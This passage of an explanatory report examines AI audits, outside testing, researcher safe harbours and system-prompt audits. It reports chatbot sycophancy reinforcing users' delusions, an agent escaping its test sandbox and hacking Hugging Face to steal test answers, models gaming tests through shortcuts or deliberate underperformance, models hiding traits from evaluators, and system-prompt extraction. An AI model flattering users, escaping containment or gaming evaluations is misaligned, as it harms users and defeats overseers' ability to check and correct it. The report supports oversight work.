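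A subpoena can reach internal documents that an outside tester would never see. If OpenAI's staff had warned that an update was too flattering and a manager had released it anyway, the emails might show it. But this subpoena arrived more than a year after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and the attorneys general had wanted testing before release.

Eight states, five of which had signed the December letter, sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave them dangerous medical advice. Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The lawsuits could make more documents public,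 though a settlement could keep them private.

The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, illustrates a weakness of voluntary safeguards. The company had restricted minors' access to some features, but forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October that these measures were incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

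The company also planned to auction the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. Oregon's attorney general obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale (Nguyen, 2026, *Keeping Kids Safe*). The monitor deals with privacy, not the chatbot's behavior, but is still an outside reviewer whom the company did not choose.

### The Georgetown proposals

Many of the attorneys general's demands match, sometimes word for word, a list that Georgetown Law (2025) had published five weeks earlier. Three former federal consumer protection officials wrote it in response to a blog post in which OpenAI estimated how many of its users showed signs of psychosis or self-harm and how often its models responded as intended. OpenAI had chosen the categories and warned that future figures might not be comparable. It had also consulted a network of clinicians, but the former officials could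 not tell how independent the clinicians were or whether they could overrule commercial goals.

Georgetown's recommendations included audits "ideally conducted by, and at minimum reviewable by government agencies". The attorneys general asked that agencies be able to review audits, but not that they conduct them. They also asked that academics and civil society groups have the right to test before release and publish freely, which Georgetown did not recommend.

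If an agency does the audit itself, the company can't choose its auditor, but the agency needs people who can do the work. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough of them. The British and American government testers who found flaws before release show that it can be done, but they work for specialised national bodies, and a typical state consumer protection office has nothing similar. Reviewing somebody else's audit takes fewer people, because a couple of specialists could read the report, request some of the logs and rerun a sample of the tests. A state could also choose the auditor itself and make the company pay. Neither Georgetown nor the attorneys general proposed this, but it would cost the state little and stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

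Georgetown also wants companies to publish research on two features of chatbots that might make sycophancy worse. The first is long-term memory, which lets a chatbot use what a person told it weeks ago. A company could run the same conversations with a long memory and a short one and compare how often the chatbot endorses a false belief. Georgetown also wants to know whether companies designed memory features to sell more subscriptions. The second feature is session length. A chatbot might correct a user's conspiracy theory in the first message but go along with it by the two-hundredth, and a test made of single questions would miss this. Outsiders can simulate long conversations, but only the company has millions of real ones, so it makes sense to ask the company for this research.

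Companies would keep a public log of incidents and how they responded to each, with target response times, such as 24 hours for the most dangerous outputs. When a company found sycophancy, it would publish the specific changes it made to its training data and tests so that an auditor could check whether they had worked. However, a company that looked harder for sycophancy would also record more of it, so a short log would not by itself show that a product was safe.

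The company would also notify users who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic outputs and give them specific examples. This is simple when a chatbot has given a thousand customers the wrong safety advice about a heater, but harder when it has spent three months agreeing with a user that his family is spying on him. The company would have to search private conversations to find him, and he might take the notice as further proof of the spying. Georgetown does not explain how to word such a notice.

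### Testing before release

Companies have good reason to hesitate before letting outsiders test an unreleased model, because they might leak secrets and the model might be dangerous.

The risk of leaks depends on what the testers need to see. An academic can test for sycophancy by talking to the model, without seeing its weights, its training data or the company's plans. She would learn that the model exists and roughly how good it is, which a competitor would like to know, but an agreement to publish nothing until launch day would remove most of that risk. Such an agreement is compatible with the attorneys general's demand if the date is fixed in advance and the company cannot postpone it when it dislikes the findings. Government auditors who need more sensitive material could work under confidentiality rules like those for private auditors.

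The danger is more serious for some tests. In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of an AI agent built on two of its most advanced models, one of them unreleased, with some safeguards switched off. The agent escaped from the supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues said the company did not realise its agent was responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

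A university with a small computing budget would probably have contained the agent no better. The incident is a good reason not to send such a model to every academic who asks, but it hardly justifies trusting companies to test alone. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of evaluation until it could show that it had the tests under control. Eleven of them had also signed the December letter. Their two requests are consistent, because a sycophancy test needs only a chat window with the safeguards on, while a hacking test may need attack tools and a model with its safeguards off. Academics could run sycophancy tests before release, and a few secure government laboratories could run the hacking tests.

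Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access programme with an independent mediator, so that the company would no longer choose which academics test its models.

### What deters outside testers

Anyone with an account can test a released model until the company closes the account. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can end a project and stop the researcher's other work with the same model.

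Companies' terms of service give them grounds to close the accounts of outside researchers who test their models. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching a model's guardrails, as red teams try to do. Four also prohibited creating harmful content, such as content about suicide. A researcher who pretends to be a suicidal teenager to see how a chatbot responds could therefore lose her account, even though this is one of the most useful tests of sycophancy that an outsider could run.

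American law adds to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research, but a lawyer at the security company HackerOne says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that existing protections generally cover only security flaws. They may therefore not cover research into sycophancy, because a chatbot that flatters people has a flaw but not a security flaw.

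Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted works, may also deter researchers. Researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI, but the U.S. Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, attributed the researchers' problems to companies' control over their platforms, not to section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. She may well have been right, since a company that can close researchers' accounts has little need to sue them. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its next round of exemptions in June.

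### Safe harbour for good-faith researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to offer a legal safe harbour, by promising not to sue researchers who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and a technical one, by promising not to suspend their accounts for doing so. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Brundage and colleagues, who favour confidential audits, also want a safe harbour and point out that companies could offer one by contract without waiting for a law.

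A criminal who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The legal promise handles this fairly well, because a court can decide afterwards whether the person followed the rules, and research that was already illegal gets no protection. The technical promise is harder to keep, because the company has to decide whether to block an account while the suspicious messages are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could suspend accounts first and offer a transparent appeal. Advance vouching would suit academics better than unknown hobbyists who find a problem by accident and would have to rely on the appeal.

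AI developers protect outside researchers unevenly. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated that finding a year later. Some companies reward people who find security flaws. CyberScoop reported in January 2026 that OpenAI runs a network of outside testers, but OpenAI selects them and commissions their work, and some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks to coordinate the timing. Its policy defines good-faith research as looking for a reportable vulnerability, so a study of whether its models flatter users might not qualify.

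HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim against them. HackerOne named Anthropic among its customers but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the new safe harbour.

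Even a researcher with full protection would usually see only the chatbot's outputs. This matters less for sycophancy than for many other risks, because the outputs are what harm the user. But if a chatbot gives a good answer, the researcher may not be able to tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. She also cannot check a company's claim that it tested the model before release. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, concludes that full assurance will often require the company's cooperation. An attorney general can compel that cooperation. If a researcher publishes a hundred conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion, the attorney general can subpoena the test records and find out whether the company already knew.

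## The case against relying on audits

Technology trade associations object to mandatory AI audits, arguing that nobody yet knows how to do them properly, and would rather let developers arrange their own outside testing. Some academics object instead because they worry that companies will pass easy audits and use the results to avoid harder questions.

Not all developers side with the trade associations. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois audit bill. OpenAI has also published a detailed account of the outside testing it already arranges, which gives a good idea of what testing would remain if no law required audits.

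### Outside testing arranged by developers

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside assessment. Independent laboratories run their own tests on early versions of a model. Specialists such as biologists try the model on problems from their field and judge how much it would help a novice. Other experts review OpenAI's methods without repeating its tests. OpenAI hopes outsiders will notice its blind spots and keep its staff from just confirming what they already believe.

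OpenAI had outside experts review how it tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and modify. To find out how dangerous a criminal could make the model, OpenAI's staff tried retraining it for biological and cyber attacks. Few outside organisations have the computers or expertise to repeat the experiment. OpenAI instead spent several weeks showing the experts its methods and results. It changed the experiment on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. An annual compliance audit might have come months after the release, when OpenAI could no longer have recalled the weights.

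OpenAI's testers also get some kinds of access that the Illinois Act does not mention. For GPT-5, some tested versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. A company may well give more access to testers it has invited than to an auditor whose report goes to the attorney general.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sees similar benefits. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that outsiders can confirm a developer's work, test the model by different methods, or supply missing expertise. If a developer finds that its model falls just short of a dangerous level of skill, an outsider can rerun the relevant tests. A reviewer can also ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles.

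The Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" a developer's internal safety work. The developer's staff know the system best, and few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. This is efficient, since a weak model needs less scrutiny than one close to a danger threshold, but it also lets the developer decide which models count as weak. The Forum's report does not cover audits required by regulators, so its advice is not an argument against the Illinois law.

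Advice on how to test AI systems keeps changing, which is a reason not to write test methods into law. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier tests treated a model as a chatbot that answers questions, whereas current models use tools and work through long tasks. Results now depend heavily on the software around the model and the computing budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten times the computing budget in a hacking test, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

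Models can also raise their scores by exploiting shortcuts in a test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes that came from shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI therefore wants testers to publish what claim they were testing, how they set up the test, and how they looked for such distortions. Auditors could follow this advice under the Illinois Act, which refers only to best practices.

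The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Sycophancy, the trait that worries the attorneys general, is a propensity, so the developers' most detailed guidance does not cover how to test for it.

### Who approves the findings

Outside testers of OpenAI's unreleased models sign confidentiality agreements with the company, which reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has released require this approval in writing before publication. They also classify the contract's terms, and anything testers discover by using an unreleased model, as OpenAI's confidential information.

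OpenAI describes its review of testers' reports before publication as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular among those that have published after review. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. These terms are reasonable for protecting secrets, but readers cannot tell from a list of published reports whether the company has ever blocked one, and a tester who expects a refusal may soften a finding before submitting it.

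The attorneys general asked for publication without the company's approval. Even the Illinois Act gives the company less control than a right of approval would, because a developer can redact the auditor's report but has to publish the rest.

### The trade associations' objections

In June 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the governor of Illinois to veto SB 315, the audit bill. CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) warns that, without recognised standards or auditor licensing, the audits could become "process for process's sake". The association wanted the state to find out first whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, and how anyone would hold them to account.

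Bos (2026) testified for another trade association, NetChoice, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. She argued that companies would have to hire auditors who do not exist and have them apply standards nobody has written, or risk fines of up to $3 million. She also asked how an auditor could tell whether a risk was "unreasonable": "Is a 0.1% chance reasonable? 0.01%?" That is a good question, but an Illinois auditor will seldom have to answer it, because the audit mostly compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own safety framework.

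A week later Bos asked the governor to veto the bill or strike out the audit section. She argued that spending on compliance takes money away from safety research, and that start-ups would suffer most. However, the Act requires audits only of large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost even the smallest of these only about 0.1% of its annual revenue.

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) said the bill did not make clear who would be liable if a developer released a model and a customer modified it into something dangerous. The question matters most for open models. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network feared that people would lose the chance to adapt these models for law or medicine, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

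Most businesses that adapt an open model are far too small for the audit to cover them. The more plausible danger is that a large developer, unsure what it would be responsible for, stops releasing open models. Lawmakers could prevent that by stating who is responsible for modifications. OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment also suggests that auditors could examine a developer's pre-release tests of how dangerous a model becomes after retraining.

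The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Kudon countered that no American company is accredited to audit frontier models. Both can be right, because a firm can have the skills to do audits without being accredited. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the bill also makes it hard to believe Bos's claim that no regulated company could realistically comply.

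### The federal government's objection

The Trump administration objects to states making separate rules. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a January memo from the attorney general to staff, quotes the president's warning of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that would burden start-ups in particular. The task force is to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds including unconstitutional interference with interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

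The task force cannot cancel a state law by itself. *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that Congress has passed no statute overriding the states, so the government has to persuade a court. In April the government joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law. The officials quoted in Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) objected that Colorado was forcing companies to build diversity policies into their products, an objection that has little to do with audits.

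New York and California do not require an audit like Illinois's, so for now state audit requirements conflict little, though a developer facing 50 different audits would have a real grievance. A single federal audit requirement would also answer the objection. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, takes roughly this view in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He warns against a patchwork and wants federal experts, not states, to lead technical testing, but he says states and Congress should require "independent, objective audits".

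### Do missing standards count against audits?

The trade associations' best argument is that AI safety has no agreed standards. Without them, an auditor cannot judge whether a developer's pass mark is strict enough, but can still discover from the logs that the developer released a version it had never tested. The lack of standards should therefore limit what auditors conclude, but it does not make their work pointless.

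The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments are hard to compare because technical standards are lacking, but its members commission them anyway.

The CCIA would study the problem before requiring anything. A study costs little and might prevent a bad law, but it would probably start by confirming that auditors are few and standards are missing, which both sides already know. It would not give anyone a reason to train auditors or write standards. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the Illinois law will provide that reason, because developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare and will need methods by then. This is a prediction, and the first audits may be poor, but a legal deadline is a stronger incentive than a study.

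John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained on 13 May that nothing in the bill would prevent "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". About a week later, amendments clarified who could do the audits and what they should include, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected that auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations".

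Waiting for official specifications also has a drawback. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* observes that when they are late, companies certify their own systems and in practice set the standard. The Illinois law only partly avoids this problem, since the developer writes the framework that the auditor applies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that some developers use wording such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A company cannot break that promise, so an auditor cannot usefully check it. The center wants other states to set minimum standards for the frameworks, and suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

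Such guidance would also answer the trade associations' fairest complaint, that a developer could hire a competent auditor in good faith and find out only when sued that the state wanted a different kind of audit.

### Audits that legitimise what they do not check

Audit-washing, a word modelled on "greenwashing", means using an audit to look accountable without being accountable. The underlying worry is older than AI. Accounting scholars have written since the 1970s about an "expectation gap" between what financial auditors can verify and what readers of the accounts expect of them. An investor may take a clean audit opinion to mean the company is free of fraud, and the company has no reason to correct that impression.

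Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* that the people who fund and build AI benefit from "decoys" that occupy critics, journalists and policymakers and often create an "illusion of accountability". An undemanding audit could be one of these decoys. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill is weak evidence either way. On this view it is a bad sign, because companies are unlikely to endorse a test they might fail, but a careful company would also welcome an audit that it expected to pass honestly.

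Bos, who opposes the audits on behalf of industry, told Illinois legislators that an audit against undefined requirements "becomes theater". She concluded that the state should drop the audit requirement. Someone who wants stricter regulation could accept her premise and ask for clearer requirements instead.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, examine cryptographic and statistical methods for checking claims about AI systems that outsiders cannot inspect freely. The designers of these methods have to simplify questions about responsible behaviour so that a computer can settle them. Paris and colleagues argue that the simplifications rest on systematic fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest companies and lead people to trust the checks too much.

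Suppose the appliance shop publishes a cryptographic proof of its chatbot's 97% score. Even a flawless proof does not rule out an easy or hand-picked set of questions. A customer who reads "mathematically verified" may therefore trust the chatbot more than if the shop had offered no proof, without good reason.

This should concern Brundage and colleagues, who hope to use similar proofs in their most demanding audits. It matters less for an auditor who can also ask the staff how they chose the questions. Paris and colleagues want verification to combine technical and non-technical methods, so their argument is a better case for broader audits than for no audits.

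### The audit gap

The academic critics also doubt that auditors can check what matters most. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control, but most tests only record what the model does. A model that hides a bad trait during a test leaves the same record as a model without the trait. Passing is still some evidence that a model lacks the trait, because the test can catch models that show it, but passing cannot rule out concealment.

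The "audit gap" is the difference between the access to a model needed to check the claims a law or guideline calls for and the access that outside testers routinely get. It has been estimated for individual laws and guidelines on a five-step scale: the model's behaviour, documents, grey-box access, white-box access, and inspectors embedded by a state. For example, there is a gap if checking a claim needs grey-box access but testers can only observe the model's behaviour.

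Seth and Sankarapu applied this to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and discussed seven in detail. Each of the seven had a gap on at least one of its claims. Singapore's AI Verify came closest to having none, because it breaks broad principles into specific tests. California's 2025 frontier AI law did worst. Lawmakers had dropped an earlier bill's requirement for outside safety checks but still expected developers to assess catastrophic risks.

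The inventory is less reliable than it looks, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of its 21 entries against the original legal text and had to judge for themselves what evidence each law assumes. California's law does not require an audit, so its poor rating reflects how hard it would be to check a developer's statements rather than a failure by any auditor.

They advise matching the evidence to the claim. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a certain skill, or that its bias is within certain limits. By the same reasoning, tests could support a claim that a chatbot wrongly agreed with users in 2% of a defined set of conversations, but not a claim that it has no tendency to flatter.

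For harder claims, they propose a trial in which outsiders also look inside the model. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would supply three kinds of evidence besides the refusal rate:

- a linear probe, which is a simple statistical test that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether it has received such a request;
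- an experiment showing which internal parts the refusals depend on, by disabling them and seeing whether the model stops refusing;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to show that the training produced the mechanism.

An independent body would set the pass marks in advance. An outside verifier would then repeat the work in a sealed environment with a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if the attempt failed.

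Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest frontier models. They admit it could replace one kind of false confidence with another, because a probe can give the right answers without having found the mechanism that makes the model safe. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to prove less.

### Is a weak audit worse than none?

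A weak audit does harm when people rely on it instead of a better check. Suppose ten retailers each plan to spend a week testing a chatbot before they buy it, and one of them would have found that it describes a recalled heater as safe. The seller then shows them a clean audit that covered only questions about returns, and all ten cancel their tests, which leaves their customers less safe. If the retailers had never planned any tests, the same audit would have done little harm and might have caught a mistake.

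For catastrophic risks, the second case is closer to the truth, because few customers could test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Lawmakers are the most likely to relax, since they may think they have dealt with the problem. Yet the trade associations fought hard against even the modest Illinois audit. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed from the law after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Companies would not have fought these requirements if they saw weak audits mainly as free publicity.

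A weak audit would be much more harmful if passing it protected a company in court. CTA complained that the Illinois bill had no clear safe harbour for companies that follow the rules. With such protection, a family suing over a disaster could lose because the company had passed a three-week document review. California avoids this by not letting courts treat an audit as conclusive.

The wording of the report can also mislead readers. In Illinois the full report must describe the auditor's methods, but many people will read only the developer's summary. "Substantially complied" would mislead fewer of them if it were followed by a statement that the auditor had not tested the model.

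## Whether system prompts show how a system behaves

A system prompt contains only a company's instructions to its chatbot, so reading it can't establish whether the chatbot follows them. A customer with a smoking heater depends on the chatbot's actual response. Prompts are attractive to audit because an auditor, judge or legislator can read most of them in an afternoon without access to the model's internal workings.

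### The AISPA method

Lin and colleagues published AISPA, their method for auditing system prompts, in July 2026. Auditors look for instructions on eight matters that affect users:

- identity: whether the model discloses that it is an AI;
- truthfulness: whether it admits uncertainty and avoids making things up;
- privacy: whether it limits the collection and sharing of personal data;
- safe actions: whether it checks a step, such as changing a file, before taking it;
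- user agency: whether it respects users' choices or manipulates them;
- unsafe requests: whether it refuses to help with harmful or illegal acts;
- harm prevention: whether it avoids dangerous advice and points people in trouble to professional help;
- fairness: whether it avoids stereotypes and political slant.

Lin and colleagues tie each of these to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as Article 12 for privacy. This gives the list a widely accepted basis, but the Declaration is too general to settle many arguments about a shop's chatbot.

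The auditors divide the prompt into passages, usually of one sentence each. They don't score any passage that the product could not work without, such as an instruction to store users' preferences with a particular tool. If the same sentence also forbids storing sensitive information, they score that part. A passage gets +1 if it protects users and −1 if it works against them, and it can be scored on more than one of the eight matters.

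A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first proposes passages, with instructions to include anything that might be relevant. Trained annotators then reject its weaker proposals and add passages it missed, and three experts review the result. A −1 stands only if all three experts agree, because a mistaken one could unfairly damage a company's reputation. The method therefore probably undercounts problematic instructions. The six annotators agreed closely (a score of 0.933) in a trial before the work began, but it covered only 20 passages.

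Suppose the appliance shop's prompt has four lines. An AISPA audit might mark them like this:

| Instruction | Likely mark |
|---|---|
| "Answer questions about our products and accept returns within 30 days." | None, because this is the chatbot's basic job |
| "If a customer reports smoke, give the safety line's number at once." | +1 for harm prevention |
| "Do not mention the free repair scheme unless the customer asks." | Disputed |
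| "Never contradict a customer." | −1 for truthfulness |

Two of the experts might think the third line cheats customers out of free repairs, while the other thinks no shop has to advertise every offer. The line would then not be scored −1, though the experts could set it aside as a grey area.

Lin and colleagues also calculate a balance for each prompt by subtracting the problematic marks from the protective ones and dividing by the total. The shop's prompt has one of each, so its balance is 0%. Adding "Stay polite and neutral", which resembles an instruction that Lin and colleagues count as protective, would raise the balance to 33%. Even with that addition, the chatbot would still be instructed never to contradict the man who keeps his heater next to the curtains.

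### What the 88 prompts contained

The detailed results cover 2,420 marks on 1,818 passages, with 2,346 of the marks protective and 74 problematic. These counts do not match the 3,249 instructions given in the paper's abstract, but they are safer to use.

Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had one on each of the eight matters. Thirty-four products had at least one problematic instruction. The most common kind, found in 18.2% of products, undermined user agency, often by telling a coding assistant or other agent to carry out its plans without asking the user first.

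The average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by late 2025, and the average number of protective marks rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth. Part of this change may come from differences in the mix of products each quarter.

Anthropic's products did best, averaging 62.3 protective marks and 0.1 problematic ones. Venice's did worst, averaging 2.0 and 3.0. One problem with this comparison is that Anthropic's own model proposed the first set of marks, although people checked them. A bigger problem is that long prompts have more room for protective instructions, and the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 was 102,000 characters long. A company that has thoroughly trained its model to refuse weapons requests may see no need to include that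 instruction in the prompt, which would lower its score.

The experts classed 29 passages in 15 products as grey areas. They include an instruction never to end a conversation or suggest ending it, and another to "GO WILD with mimicking a human being". The headline figures exclude these passages, although an attorney general investigating how chatbots keep lonely people talking would probably start with them.

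### Leaked and published prompts

Lin and colleagues took the prompts from six public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub. Companies had disclosed some of the prompts, and outsiders had extracted others, typically by getting a chatbot to repeat its instructions. A chatbot can invent a plausible prompt when asked for the real one. The people who run the collections told Lin and colleagues that they check for this by repeating each extraction in separate chats and comparing the results.

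Lin and colleagues also compared the collections and found that 50 of the 88 prompts had a counterpart for the same product in another collection. Of those 50, 22 overlapped with their counterparts by more than 70%, and eight were nearly identical. An authentic prompt can still have a low overlap, because companies change prompts often and some collectors leave out tool descriptions. The other 38 prompts had no counterpart, so readers must rely on the collectors' own checks of their authenticity.

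The prompts are probably mostly genuine, but nobody can confirm that companies were still using them. They are also not a random sample, since products with easily extracted prompts are more likely to appear. The finding that about 40% of these products had a problematic instruction therefore can't be generalized to all AI products. The overall share could be lower or higher, because companies that hide their prompts well might be more careful in general or might have more to hide.

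Auditors would not need leaks if companies published their prompts. Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs, but most developers do not, and many tell their models to keep the prompt secret. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 users and found that they overwhelmingly wanted more openness. The researchers also used Anthropic's published prompts to show that, within months, Claude's instructions on fiction went from allowing some sexual or violent content to prohibiting graphic examples of it. Without the published prompts, an outsider testing Claude might have noticed that it had become stricter, but would have had to guess whether Anthropic intended the change.

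The prompt a developer publishes does not include the instructions that the developer's business customers add. A person using the shop's chatbot could read everything the developer had published and still not know about the repair scheme.

### Certifying the wording

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh argued in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (August 2026) that regulators should not treat system prompts as primary evidence of safety. A prompt shows what a developer wants the model to do, but its effect can change with the phrasing, the length of the conversation, the other safeguards and the model itself, even between models in the same family.

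They also point out that people and models read instructions differently. A regulator who sees "be truthful" in a prompt has some idea of what a truthful person does, while the model responds to statistical patterns from its training. Even for people, the instruction leaves a lot open, such as whether a truthful chatbot must give sources or refuse to answer a question with a false premise.

If a regulator certified prompts by their wording, a company could pass by writing good instructions that its model doesn't follow. A dishonest company could also submit a good prompt and then retrain the model to behave differently.

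Two months earlier, the same three researchers had reviewed the evidence in *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026). They collected claims about system-level instructions from 287 papers and found that the claims often contradict one another. Some papers report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers, or that defensive instructions block many attacks. Others report that models forget instructions in long conversations, behave differently when instructions are reordered, or follow a user's instruction over a system-level one that is supposed to outrank it.

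The review is better evidence of disagreement than of how often prompts fail. Neumann and colleagues classified the papers' claims as favourable or critical and did not repeat the experiments. The papers date from 2022 to 2025, so many tested models much weaker than today's. Neumann and colleagues argue that better models will not solve the problem, because an instruction is still not evidence of behaviour. That is right in principle, but an auditor can learn more from reading a prompt when the model follows it more reliably.

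Neumann and colleagues still want auditors to consider prompts. In their August article, they ask companies to record each version of a prompt, the reasons for changing it and who approved it, and to retest the model after every change.

### Several layers of instructions

A chatbot usually has more than one set of instructions. The model's developer sets rules that nobody else can override, the business that builds the product adds its own, and the user may have saved preferences. Filters, databases and other software also affect the chatbot's answers.

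Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how the parts of an AI system can combine to cause problems that none would cause alone. In their hypothetical example, an employee who is only having a bad day writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's software classifies all this as a crisis, so the chatbot replies with a crisis plan and the employer receives a formal report. An auditor who read the chatbot's prompt might find nothing wrong with it.

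The example illustrates a practical obstacle, though it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Each company usually sees only the parts it controls. The shop cannot read all of the developer's rules, and the developer may never have considered how they would interact with "Never contradict a customer." Somebody has to test the finished chatbot to find out which instruction it follows when a customer is wrong about the heater.

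### How often models follow their developers' rules

Some developers publish long documents, separate from system prompts, describing how their models should behave. These documents allow a similar test of whether written rules predict behaviour. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against 46 rules from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Google.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented situations that would make each rule hard to follow. One OpenAI rule is to be "rationally optimistic", so GPT-4.1 wrote a message from a student who had failed an exam and wanted encouragement. Ahmed and colleagues kept 20 messages per rule, or 2,360 in all, and collected replies from 16 models. Other models then judged whether each reply followed the rule.

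In the main comparison, each developer's model judged its own answers against that developer's rules, on the theory that a model should at least satisfy those rules by its own judgement. By this measure, Anthropic's model followed its rules 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. Using judge models from all three companies changed the results little.

Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose messages that would produce a mixture of good and bad replies, so these figures, including Claude's 18%, do not show how often the models break their rules in ordinary conversations. Google's rules came from a 2022 research paper about a chatbot called Sparrow, and Google may not have meant them to apply to its later Gemini models. All the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

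One OpenAI rule told models to help prevent imminent harm, but to do so with a disclaimer and generic advice. The judges marked models as breaking this rule for explaining how to perform CPR, even though the situation called for it. An auditor would want to know that the rule was partly at fault, but a reader who saw only the low score might conclude that the models disregarded people's safety.

SpecEval therefore shows that a model's behaviour can differ a good deal from its developer's written rules, though not how often this happens in normal use. Auditors could use the same approach on a system prompt. To test the shop's instruction about smoke, they could write 20 messages from customers who describe the problem in different ways, including one who mentions a "funny smell" and then asks about a refund. The replies would be much better evidence of how the system behaves than the instruction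 itself.

### Detecting a silent change

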